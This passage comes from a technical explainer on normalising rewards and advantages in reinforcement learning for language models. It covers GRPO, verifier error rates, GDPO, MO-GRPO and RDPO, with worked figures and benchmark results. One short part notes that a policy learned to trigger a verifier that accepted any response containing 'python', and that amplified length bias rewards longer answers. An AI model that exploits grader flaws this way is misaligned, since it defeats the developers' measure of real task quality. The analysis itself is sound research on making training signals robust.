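The mean squared advantage is therefore the share of the task's variance that lies within groups. Suppose half the prompts in a mathematics task have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.1. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance within groups is 0.09, so the mean squared advantage is 0.36. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.5, the mean squared advantage would be 1.

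For a reward model, the variance of the group means includes the arbitrary offset for each prompt. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within groups and the offsets have a standard deviation of 3, σ_task is √10 ≈ 3.16 and the mean squared advantage is 0.1. The writing task would lose influence for a reason unrelated to writing quality. Computing σ_task from the average variance within groups, instead of the variance of all the task's rewards, would avoid this because each group's offset cancels.

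The running spread also lags behind changes in the policy. With a decay of 0.99, it takes about 69 updates for the weight of old data to fall by half. At the start of training, the estimate can be unstable and produce extreme advantages, so Feng and colleagues clip them to the interval from −5 to 5. Advantages can also become extreme when the policy solves a task almost every time. If 99% of responses are correct, σ_task approaches 0.1, and a single wrong response in a group of eight gets an advantage of −0.875 / 0.1 ≈ −8.8 before clipping, compared with −2.65 under group statistics.

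### Noise in groups with little variation

The main cost of dividing by the group's own spread is that it amplifies noise. Suppose a reward is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, with spreads of σ_q and σ_e within a group. The share of the mean squared advantage that comes from the error is

σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

The total is always 1, so error makes up a larger share of it as differences in quality shrink. With σ_e = 0.1, the error's share is 4% when σ_q = 0.5, 50% when σ_q = 0.1, and 80% when σ_q = 0.05. The share therefore tends to grow as the policy improves and its responses to a prompt become more alike.

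The advantages are ±1 both in a writing group with the earlier scores of 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.70 and in a mathematics group with two correct and two wrong answers. Centring alone would give advantages of ±0.005 in the writing group and ±0.5 in the mathematics group, so the mathematics group would have 100 times as much influence.

A reward model's errors are often systematic. Random errors slow learning but cancel out over many updates, whereas systematic errors keep pushing the policy in the same direction. If a reward model adds 0.01 to the scores of longer responses, this has little effect on the advantages in groups with large differences in quality. But in groups of equally good responses, dividing by the group spread magnifies the 0.01 difference and length alone determines the advantages, which can give the policy a strong incentive to write longer responses.

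Binary rewards cannot produce a tiny spread, but dividing by the group's standard deviation still gives rare verifier errors a large weight. Suppose 1% of responses to a hard problem are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these and 2% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of the accepted responses are then wrong. Most groups of eight with any accepted responses have only one, and it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it is right or wrong.

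### Verifier errors

For binary rewards, a simple formula relates a verifier's errors to the strength of the training signal. Let ρ₊ be the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and ρ₋ the false negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the expected reward for a response whose true correctness is r* (0 or 1) as

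E[r | r*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*

Subtracting the baseline removes the constant ρ₊. The remaining signal is the true one multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, one study in the survey found that a rule-based check rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J = 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J = 0.50. With centring alone, a less reliable verifier has less influence, and the expected update from the language-model verifier is half as large as it would be without errors.

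Dividing by the group spread hides this loss. The effect is clearest if the trainer averages many independent verdicts from the language-model verifier. A correct response then scores about 0.84 and a wrong one about 0.34, a difference of J. In a group with two correct and two wrong responses, the centred rewards are ±0.25, half the ±0.5 that a perfect verifier would give. The group spread is also 0.25, so dividing by it cancels J and gives ±1, the same as with a perfect verifier.

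With a single verdict per response, J does not cancel, but the mean squared advantage is still 1. Gupta and Joshi note that the spread then adds a further factor to the signal. To find it, let p be the true pass rate. The verifier accepts a share p̃ = ρ₊ + Jp of responses, and the strength of the expected signal, relative to GRPO with a perfect verifier, is

J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(p̃(1 − p̃))

This is also the correlation between the verdicts and true correctness.

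| Verifier | J, centring alone | Dividing, p = 0.1 | Dividing, p = 0.5 | Dividing, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Language-model verifier | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

False positives are most harmful on hard prompts, where accepting a few wrong answers greatly increases the spread by which the trainer divides, and false negatives are most harmful on easy prompts for the same reason. At p = 0.5, correctness accounts for about 81% of the mean squared advantage with the rule-based check but only 26% with the language-model verifier, as measured by the squared correlation, even though the two verifiers produce equally large advantages.

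The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors of this kind mostly slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic task, a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A low average error rate gives little protection because training makes the responses that trigger the error more common.

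### Floors and minimum gaps

With the small constant ε that trainers usually add to the divisor, the GRPO advantage is

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Adding ε to the standard deviation suppresses noise only if ε is about as large as the noise. For the writing group, with a spread of 0.005, ε = 0.000001 leaves the advantages at almost exactly ±1. With ε = 0.05 they fall to ±0.09, while those of the mathematics group fall only to ±0.91.

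A floor has a similar effect but leaves larger spreads unchanged:

A = (r − μ) / max(σ, σ_min)

With σ_min = 0.05, the writing group's advantages are ±0.1 and the mathematics group's are still ±1. Work on PopArt also bounded σ, but mainly for numerical stability. Hessel and colleagues kept it between 0.0001 and 1,000,000, and the comparison in *Return-based Scaling* kept it between 0.001 and 1,000. To suppress noise, the floor has to match the size of the grader's error, in the same units as its scores. If a judge's scores vary between readings, a developer can estimate the error by scoring the same responses several times. Repeated scoring cannot measure the error of a reward model that always gives the same text the same score, or any bias that recurs with every reading.

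A floor on the standard deviation also shrinks the advantages that come from small but real differences in reward. Suppose one of eight responses meets all 12 items on a checklist and the others each miss one. The standard deviation is 0.028, and the best response would get an advantage of +2.65 without a floor. A floor of 0.05 reduces this to +1.46.

A minimum-gap rule sets all advantages in a group to zero if its highest and lowest scores differ by less than a threshold δ. It extends the usual practice of discarding groups with identical rewards, which almost never occur with continuous scores. None of the methods above includes such a rule, so there is no measurement of how well it works. One drawback is its abrupt cutoff. With δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.049 produces no update, while a gap of 0.051 produces one of full strength. Another is that δ has to increase with group size, because larger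 samples contain more extreme errors. For normally distributed errors, the expected gap between the highest and lowest errors is 2.8 standard deviations in a group of eight and 3.5 in a group of 16.

Dividing by a task's running spread suppresses noise without a separate threshold if most of the task's groups contain real differences. The table compares the root-mean-square size of the advantages for a mathematics group and two groups scored by a judge. All methods subtract the group mean.

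| Divisor | Mathematics, spread 0.5 | Judge, real differences, spread 0.1 | Judge, noise, spread 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Group spread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group spread, floor of 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Batch spread of 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Task spreads of 0.5 and 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the policy improves until the scores in nearly all the judge's groups differ only by noise, the running spread for that task also falls towards 0.005, and the noise regains its full weight. A floor of 0.05 on the running spread would keep the advantages produced by noise at about 0.1.

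## Normalising each reward before adding them

Group, batch and task statistics are all computed from a single reward per response. If that reward is a sum, dividing it scales every component equally, so a reward model with widely spread scores still outweighs an answer check. Normalising each reward before adding them avoids this. Ichihara and colleagues proposed this method in 2025 as MO-GRPO (multi-objective GRPO). In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), a version with adjustable weights and one more normalisation.

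### How the two methods work

GDPO starts with a group of G responses to one prompt, each scored by n rewards. The trainer first applies the GRPO formula to every reward separately:

A_k = (r_k − group mean of r_k) / (group spread of r_k)

It then multiplies each result by a weight that the developer has chosen, and adds them:

A_sum = w₁A₁ + … + w_nA_n

Finally, it normalises these sums over all the responses in the batch:

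Â = (A_sum − batch mean) / (batch spread + ε)

Each A_k averages zero within its group, so the batch mean of A_sum is also zero and the last step only divides. This step is meant to stop the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. With n uncorrelated rewards and weights of 1, A_sum has a standard deviation of √n before this division. Liu and colleagues found that runs without it sometimes failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to train language models to improve molecules, also found the step important for stable training.

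MO-GRPO adds the normalised rewards with a weight of 1 each and has no batch step. GDPO's batch step divides all the advantages by the same number, so GDPO with equal weights ranks the responses exactly as MO-GRPO does and differs only in the size of the update.

Ichihara and colleagues prove that if K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the MO-GRPO advantage. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the GRPO advantage, but 0.71 each with the MO-GRPO advantage. They also prove that changing a reward's units does not change the MO-GRPO advantage. Suppose response A passes an answer check worth 1 point and gets 0.2 from a judge, while response B fails the check and gets 0.8. A has the higher raw sum, 1.2 to 0.8. If the judge's scores are multiplied by 10, B has the higher raw sum, 8 to 3. Normalising each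 reward separately gives the same advantages in both cases.

Normalising puts the rewards on comparable scales, but the developer still has to choose their weights. For the earlier group of four responses, scored by an answer check and a reward model, the table gives the standardised scores, their sum, and the sum when correctness has a weight of 1.5.

| Response | Correctness, standardised | Reward model, standardised | Equal weights | Correctness weighted 1.5 |
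|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +1 | −1.46 | −0.46 | +0.04 |
| 2 (correct) | +1 | −0.37 | +0.63 | +1.13 |
| 3 (wrong) | −1 | +0.73 | −0.27 | −0.77 |
| 4 (wrong) | −1 | +1.10 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

With equal weights, response 1 still ranks below both wrong responses, and the batch step cannot change this order. Giving correctness a weight of 1.5 is enough to reinforce both correct responses and discourage both wrong ones, whereas raw scores required a weight of more than 8. The larger weight depended on the reward model's units, so it would have to change with every new reward model. The weight of 1.5 sets the priority given to correctness and can stay the same if only the units change.

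### Combinations of rewards that share an advantage

Liu and colleagues argue against adding rewards before normalising them, mainly because doing so loses information. In their example, a prompt has two responses, and each response receives two rewards that are either 0 or 1, so its total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
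| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantages for totals of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2. They argue that the second case deserves a stronger update, because the better response satisfies both rewards and the other satisfies neither. GDPO makes it twice as strong. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1. Dividing by G would give ±1 and ±2. The choice multiplies every advantage by the same factor if all groups have the same size, so GDPO's batch step cancels it.)

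A related loss of information can occur within one group. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish between sets of rewards with the same weighted sum, while separate normalisation generally can. Suppose one of eight responses is correct and six are short enough. A correct response that is too long and a wrong one that is short both total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Separate normalisation gives the first +2.65 − 1.73 = +0.91 and the second −0.38 + 0.58 = +0.20. The correct response scores higher because correctness is rarer in this group than brevity.

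*GDPO* also makes a claim about three responses that does not hold. It considers totals of (1, 1, 1) that come from r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1), and states that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages where GRPO produces none. Using the standard deviation that divides by G, the standardised scores are

r₁: +0.71, +0.71, −1.41

r₂: −0.71, −0.71, +1.41

They cancel exactly, so with equal weights GDPO gives (0, 0, 0) as well.

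The same happens with any two rewards that have a constant sum. If r₁ + r₂ = c for every response in the group, then r₂ = c − r₁. Its mean is c − μ₁ and its spread is the same as that of r₁, so

(r₂ − μ₂) / σ₂ = (c − r₁ − c + μ₁) / σ₁ = −(r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁

and the two standardised scores add up to zero. With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO therefore never extracts a signal from a group whose totals are all equal.

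It can do so with three. Take four responses with these rewards, each of which totals 1:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | GRPO | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 |

The first reward has a spread of 0.5 and the other two each have a spread of 0.43, so a point from either of the rarer rewards counts for slightly more. The advantages are small and come entirely from rarity. Whether that is useful depends on why a reward is rare. It may be hard to earn, or few of the four sampled responses may have happened to earn it.

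Liu and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. The count grows much faster for GDPO than for GRPO as they add responses or rewards. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises its count only slightly. A higher count means that a method distinguishes more finely between responses, but the distinctions may not be the right ones, since adding random noise to the rewards would also raise the count.

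### Effects on the size of updates

GRPO gives every group with any variation in its totals a mean squared advantage of 1. With separate normalisation, the size depends on whether the rewards agree. For two rewards with weights of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the root-mean-square of A_sum is

√(2 + 2ρ)

The spread of the summed rewards within a group is 2 if the rewards agree perfectly, 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they are exactly opposed. In the four-response example, where ρ = −0.91, it is only 0.42. If the batch has a spread of 1.41, the final advantages are −0.33, +0.45, −0.19 and +0.07, so this group has little influence on the update. That seems reasonable when the graders contradict each other, but it also means the model learns less from prompts where the objectives conflict.

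Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that positive correlations between rewards increase GRPO's divisor and so shrink the advantages for a given set of centred totals. They regard this adjustment as useful. Their method keeps the raw centred total but computes the divisor from correlations alone, so that rewards with wide spreads do not dominate the divisor.

Separate normalisation also makes a small weight effective when the main reward is constant. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, GRPO gave the one response that broke the format an advantage of −2.65, whatever the format reward's weight. With GDPO and a format weight of 0.2, that response's advantage before the batch step is 0.2 × (−2.65) = −0.53, and the other seven get +0.08 each instead of +0.38. The batch step divides the advantages in every group by the same number, including groups where correctness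 varies, so it does not undo this reduction.

Normalising each reward separately can make noise in a minor reward as important as a real difference in the main one. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0 for correctness and 0.71, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70 from a judge whose scores fluctuate by 0.01. In a raw sum, the judge has one hundredth of the influence of correctness. After standardisation, the correctness scores become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the judge's scores become +1, −1, +1 and −1. The totals are +2, 0, 0 and −2, so the second response, which is correct, has the same advantage as the third, which is wrong.

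*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the variance of GRPO's gradient estimate under this kind of noise. The bound rises fourfold if a reward's spread within the group halves while the noise stays the same. Under GDPO, the problem can arise separately for each reward, and a wide spread in one reward no longer keeps the noise in another from being amplified. Setting a minimum on the spread used to normalise each reward would limit this amplification, as it does for a single reward.

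In a batch with several tasks, the number of rewards per task also affects the size of each task's advantages. If mathematics has two uncorrelated rewards and writing has three, all with weights of 1, their summed advantages have standard deviations of 1.41 and 1.73. The batch step divides both by the same number, so writing's advantages are still typically 1.22 times as large as those of mathematics. If the three writing rewards have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the ratio rises to 1.73. A developer could correct for this by applying the batch step to each task separately. Liu and colleagues trained on tool calling, mathematics and code in separate runs, so their experiments do not test a mixture.

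### Tool calling, mathematics and code

The reward ranges differed most in the tool-calling experiment, where correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format was either 0 or 1. The correctness reward compares tool names, parameter names and parameter values with those in reference calls. The format reward checks that all required fields appear in the right order. Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. They repeated each run five times and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use.

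| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by the spread | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, although its lead in format on the larger model was only 0.6 percentage points.

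Without division by the spread, the smaller model never learned the format. One likely reason is that groups whose responses differ only in format then have very small advantages. If one of four responses has the right format, the format reward's spread is 0.43. A group with two perfect and two entirely wrong tool calls has a spread of 3, about seven times as large. GRPO's division would give the two groups equal influence, so the model can learn the format from groups where correctness does not vary, even though correctness dominates the sum in the others.

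For mathematics, each of the two rewards was 0 or 1. One was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem. The table gives their accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO / GDPO | DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO / GDPO | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO / GDPO |
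|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6% / 86.2% | 94.1% / 93.9% | 93.9% / 93.9% |
| AIME | 23.1% / 29.4% | 50.2% / 53.1% | 54.6% / 56.9% |
| AMC | 64.5% / 69.0% | 83.8% / 84.0% | 85.2% / 84.3% |
| Minerva | 43.5% / 44.0% | 53.2% / 53.8% | 52.4% / 51.9% |
| Olympiad | 44.3% / 46.6% | 60.2% / 59.7% | 66.8% / 67.5% |

GDPO was ahead in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO in four, and one was a tie. The smallest model did better with GDPO on every benchmark. For the other two models, the methods differed by more than one point only on AIME, a set of difficult competition questions. Both methods left the models below their original AIME accuracy of 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%, so the length limit reduced accuracy, though by less with GDPO.

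Models trained with GDPO kept to the length limit more closely than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. On AIME, 85.6% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were too long before training, compared with 2.1% after GRPO and 0.2% after GDPO. This may be because GDPO normalises each reward separately. If 15 of 16 responses are short enough, a binary length reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, about half that of a correctness reward that half the responses earn. GDPO gives the two rewards equal standard deviations, which strengthens the pressure to shorten the last few long responses.

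The training curves also differed. In the smallest model's runs, both methods almost maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, it began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

In the coding experiment, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was trained on 24,000 problems for 400 steps. One pair of runs combined the fraction of tests passed with a length reward that counted only for programs that passed every test. A second pair added a reward for programs that compiled and ran without errors.

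| Benchmark | Tests passed, two rewards, GRPO / GDPO | Tests passed, three rewards, GRPO / GDPO | Programs with errors, three rewards, GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% / 68.3% | 68.1% / 67.8% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% / 65.8% | 65.6% / 65.6% | 3.9% / 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% / 71.2% | 69.5% / 69.4% | 2.5% / 1.8% |
| Taco | 45.1% / 48.4% | 44.4% / 45.1% | 30.0% / 28.0% |

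With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. With three, its lead almost disappeared, although it still produced fewer faulty programs and fewer overlong responses. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark but raised GRPO's on three of them. GDPO's drop fits the 1/√K result, since each reward contributes equally to the advantage unless the developer reduces its weight. If the rewards were uncorrelated, adding the third would lower the correlation between the pass rate and the advantage from 0.71 to 0.58. The rewards here are not independent, so these figures are only a guide.

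### When changing a weight has little effect

If normalising each reward separately makes the weights reflect priorities, halving a weight should noticeably change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on the correctness reward at 1 and lowering the weight on the length reward.

| Length weight | GRPO, AIME accuracy | GRPO, too long | GDPO, AIME accuracy | GDPO, too long |
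|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

With GDPO, halving the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of overlong responses by only 0.6 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, where it was still far below the original model's 85.6%. Liu and colleagues argue that shortening a response is much easier than solving a problem, so the model satisfies the length reward first at almost any weight.

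A single group shows why moderately reducing the length weight may not be enough. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long. Its standardised scores are +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length. Its summed advantage is −2.87 with a length weight of 1 and −0.94 with a weight of 0.5, and becomes positive only when the weight falls below 0.26. This example fits the GDPO results better than the GRPO results. Under GRPO, the same response would have a positive advantage at any length weight below 0.53, but the share of overlong responses did not rise when the weight was lowered from 0.75 to 0.5.

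Liu and colleagues got a steadier response to the weights after they made the length reward conditional on a correct answer.

### Translation with MO-GRPO

In the translation experiments where GRPO had raised readability at the expense of accuracy, Ichihara and colleagues found that MO-GRPO usually avoided the trade-off. For English to Japanese, it raised the Sarashina model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.69 and its readability from 0.70 to 0.76. GPT-4o-mini preferred the MO-GRPO model's output to the original model's output 76.8% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GRPO. For Llama, the rates were 68.8% and 35.6%.

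The largest difference, which was with Qwen, is also the hardest to interpret. The judge preferred MO-GRPO's output 88.8% of the time and GRPO's 53.0%, but MO-GRPO left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67. The two rewards therefore barely reflect whatever the judge liked about these translations.

The results held for groups of two, four and six responses. With GRPO, larger groups made the imbalance worse, raising the readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowering the accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.64. With MO-GRPO, both scores changed by at most 0.01. However, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO gained readability without losing accuracy.

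To test whether the statistics have to come from each group, Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and spread of each reward on an older translation dataset and used those fixed values throughout training. This also prevented the imbalance, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising by group. Fixed values may suit a mixture of domains less well, because average readability in Llama's translations ranged from 0.43 for news to 0.74 for social media posts.

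They used equal weights throughout and tested no language task with more than two rewards. They note that equal weights can be wrong when one objective matters more, such as safety over style, or when one grader is less reliable.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Later work supports separate normalisation most clearly where one reward has a much larger scale than the other. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems without reference answers. One reward was the share of sampled responses that agreed on the final answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other measured the model's confidence in its own tokens, on a scale that depends on its vocabulary size. When they added the rewards before normalising, accuracy deteriorated, and the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement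 reward. Normalising the rewards separately and weighting each by 0.5 helped, but the policy still degenerated at around step 240 unless they also penalised the small share of tokens that most reduced the variety of its responses.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a similar benefit for image generation. The image model FLUX.1-dev was trained on a checklist of whether the picture matches the prompt and on PickScore, a learned measure of human preference. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. GDPO raised PickScore by 3.5% and the checklist score by 10.5%, compared with a 6.8% checklist gain from training on the checklist alone. The paper also reports that GDPO was more effective than GRPO.

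Hu and colleagues found a much smaller advantage when they trained four coding models with seven rewards, weighted from 0.05 to 0.6. The rewards covered format, syntax, compilation, running without errors, passing every test, similarity to a reference program and speed. The table gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
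|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% |

GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. Hu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because their own method scored higher than both at every size, but they had no obvious reason to favour GRPO over GDPO. All seven rewards lay between 0 and 1, so there was less mismatch to correct than in tool calling. Jiang and colleagues also kept their rewards between 0 and 1, and found almost no difference between normalising them separately and adding them raw.

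In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes GDPO as an idea that failed.

Other criticisms apply to any method that normalises rewards separately and then adds them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that because GDPO combines the rewards before the policy update, it still weights them implicitly, and gradients from conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, use nine rewards to train models to give each remembered fact the right amount of influence on a response. They object that GDPO normalises the nine separately but then gives every token the same summed advantage, even when the response uses one fact well and another badly. Their method also normalises each reward within the group, but then assigns more of that reward's advantage to the tokens that the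 relevant facts affected.

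## Normalising by rank and removing correlation between rewards

Separate normalisation gives every reward the same mean and spread within a group, but subtraction and division leave outliers, ties and skew in place.

Suppose a reward model gives eight responses the scores 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56 and 5. After standardisation, the last response has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven lie between −0.40 and −0.36. The last response therefore accounts for half of the group's total absolute advantage and seven-eighths of the total squared advantage. If the 5 comes from a fault in the reward model, the update mostly reinforces a response that was scored wrongly. A binary reward produces almost the same pattern when only one of the eight responses earns it.

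In May 2026, Bai and colleagues proposed Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) to address both this problem and the double counting that occurs when two rewards measure overlapping qualities. RDPO first reshapes each reward's scores within the group, then removes the correlation between rewards. Finally, it adds the results and applies the same batch normalisation as GDPO.

### Spacing scores by compressed gaps

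Bai and colleagues call the reshaping step Magnitude-Aware Quantile normalisation, or MAQ. The trainer sorts the G scores that one reward gives to a group, from lowest to highest, and measures the gap between each score and the next:

gap_j = log(1 + (r_{j+1} − r_j) / (β · IQR))

IQR is the inter-quartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that reward across the batch, and β is a positive constant. The logarithm hardly changes small gaps relative to each other but compresses large ones. The trainer divides each gap by the sum of the gaps and uses the resulting shares to place the responses at positions u between 0 and 1. The advantage is

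A = Φ⁻¹(u)

where Φ⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of a standard normal distribution lies. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) = 1.96.

The reward-model scores −2, 1, 4 and 5 from the earlier four-response example have raw gaps of 3, 3 and 1. If β · IQR = 1, the compressed gaps are log 4, log 4 and log 2, which are in the ratio 2:2:1, so their shares of the total are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With the lowest response at 0, the positions are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.

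Positions of 0 and 1 cause a problem because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity and Φ⁻¹(1) is plus infinity. Bai and colleagues give no rule for keeping positions away from these ends. Rescaling all the positions to the interval from 1/(2G) to 1 − 1/(2G) gives advantages of −1.15, −0.19, +0.60 and +1.15. Clipping the positions at 0.01 and 0.99 gives −2.33, −0.25, +0.84 and +2.33, which roughly doubles the advantages of the best and worst responses.

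They also leave out the value of β, which controls how far MAQ departs from the raw scores. With a large β, the logarithm is nearly linear and the positions follow the raw distances. With a very small β, all gaps above zero become almost equal and the positions reflect little more than the order. If more than three-quarters of the responses in the batch earn a binary reward, its inter-quartile range is zero and the formula divides by zero. In a zero-variance group, all the gaps and their sum are zero. An implementation needs a rule for both cases.

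On the plainest reading of the formula, tied responses share a position, so binary rewards put all the correct responses at one end and all the wrong ones at the other. With the squeezing rule and eight responses, every correct response gets +1.53 and every wrong one −1.53, whatever the pass rate. If only one response is correct, the advantages sum to −9.2 instead of zero, and the update lowers the probability of most of the sampled responses. The batch step does not correct this, because it subtracts the same mean from every group. As with other such offsets, the main effect is probably extra noise.

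Bai and colleagues report that MAQ reduces the largest share of a group's absolute advantage held by any one response and spreads the advantage more evenly across responses. In the binary case just described, all responses have equal shares, the best possible result on both measures. But MAQ achieves this by giving the seven wrong answers much larger negative advantages (−1.53 instead of −0.38), so it is not clear that the update has improved.

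### Whitening the rewards of each task

After MAQ, each response has one advantage per reward. The trainer collects them in a vector A and keeps a running estimate of their covariance matrix, which records how much each reward varies and how closely each pair moves together:

Σ ← (1 − α)Σ + αΣ_batch

Here Σ_batch is the covariance in the current batch and α, whose value Bai and colleagues do not give, determines how quickly old data lose influence. The trainer then computes

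W = Σ^(−1/2) A

where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric, positive-definite matrix that gives the inverse of Σ when multiplied by itself. If the estimate is accurate, the components of W are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Statisticians call this whitening. RDPO starts it after five training steps, so that the first estimates have time to settle. The combined advantage before batch normalisation is

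A_sum = W₁ + … + W_n

No response receives every reward, so the trainer whitens only the rewards that a task uses, taking the rows and columns of Σ for those rewards. In the run on LongCat-Flash, general writing has three rewards and each of the other three tasks has two.

These rewards take quite different forms. The rule-based checks for instructions mostly return pass or fail, but some datasets supply intermediate scores. A generative reward model marks the checklist items, and the weighted total drops to zero if a response fails an essential one. The reward model's raw scores span a wide range, so the trainer rescales them linearly to the interval from 0 to 1. The length reward is 1 for responses shorter than a threshold, which is the average length of the model's successful responses to the same prompt before training. Above the threshold, the reward falls quadratically, so a small overrun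 reduces it only slightly.

Some correlation between these rewards is deliberate. Conditional rules reduce the length and reward-model rewards when a response fails its main requirement, so those rewards tend to fall when the main reward does.

### Two measures of a combined reward

Bai and colleagues assess a combined reward by multiplying two numbers, each at most 1. One is the balance of the effective weights, which, as given earlier, is the square of their sum divided by n times the sum of their squares. In the four-response example, the rewards have spreads of 0.5 and 2.74, so adding them raw gives a balance of 3.24² / (2 × 7.75) ≈ 0.68. GDPO gives both rewards the same weight, so its balance is 1.

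The other number measures correlation. It divides n by the sum of the absolute values of all the entries in the correlation matrix. For two rewards with correlation ρ, this becomes

1 / (1 + |ρ|)

The example has ρ = −0.91, which gives 1 / 1.91 ≈ 0.52. The product of the two numbers is 0.35 for adding raw rewards and 0.52 for GDPO.

Taking absolute values hides whether rewards are positively or negatively correlated. Rewards with a correlation of +0.91 largely repeat each other, so adding them counts the same quality twice, whereas rewards with a correlation of −0.91 largely cancel because the graders disagree about which responses are better. Both cases score 0.52, although they need different remedies.

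RDPO had a higher product than GDPO throughout training. This confirms that the procedure reduces correlation, as designed, but isn't independent evidence that the update is better. With two rewards, whitening can raise the correlation measure from 0.52 to 1 without changing the relative advantages of any two responses.

### What whitening can change

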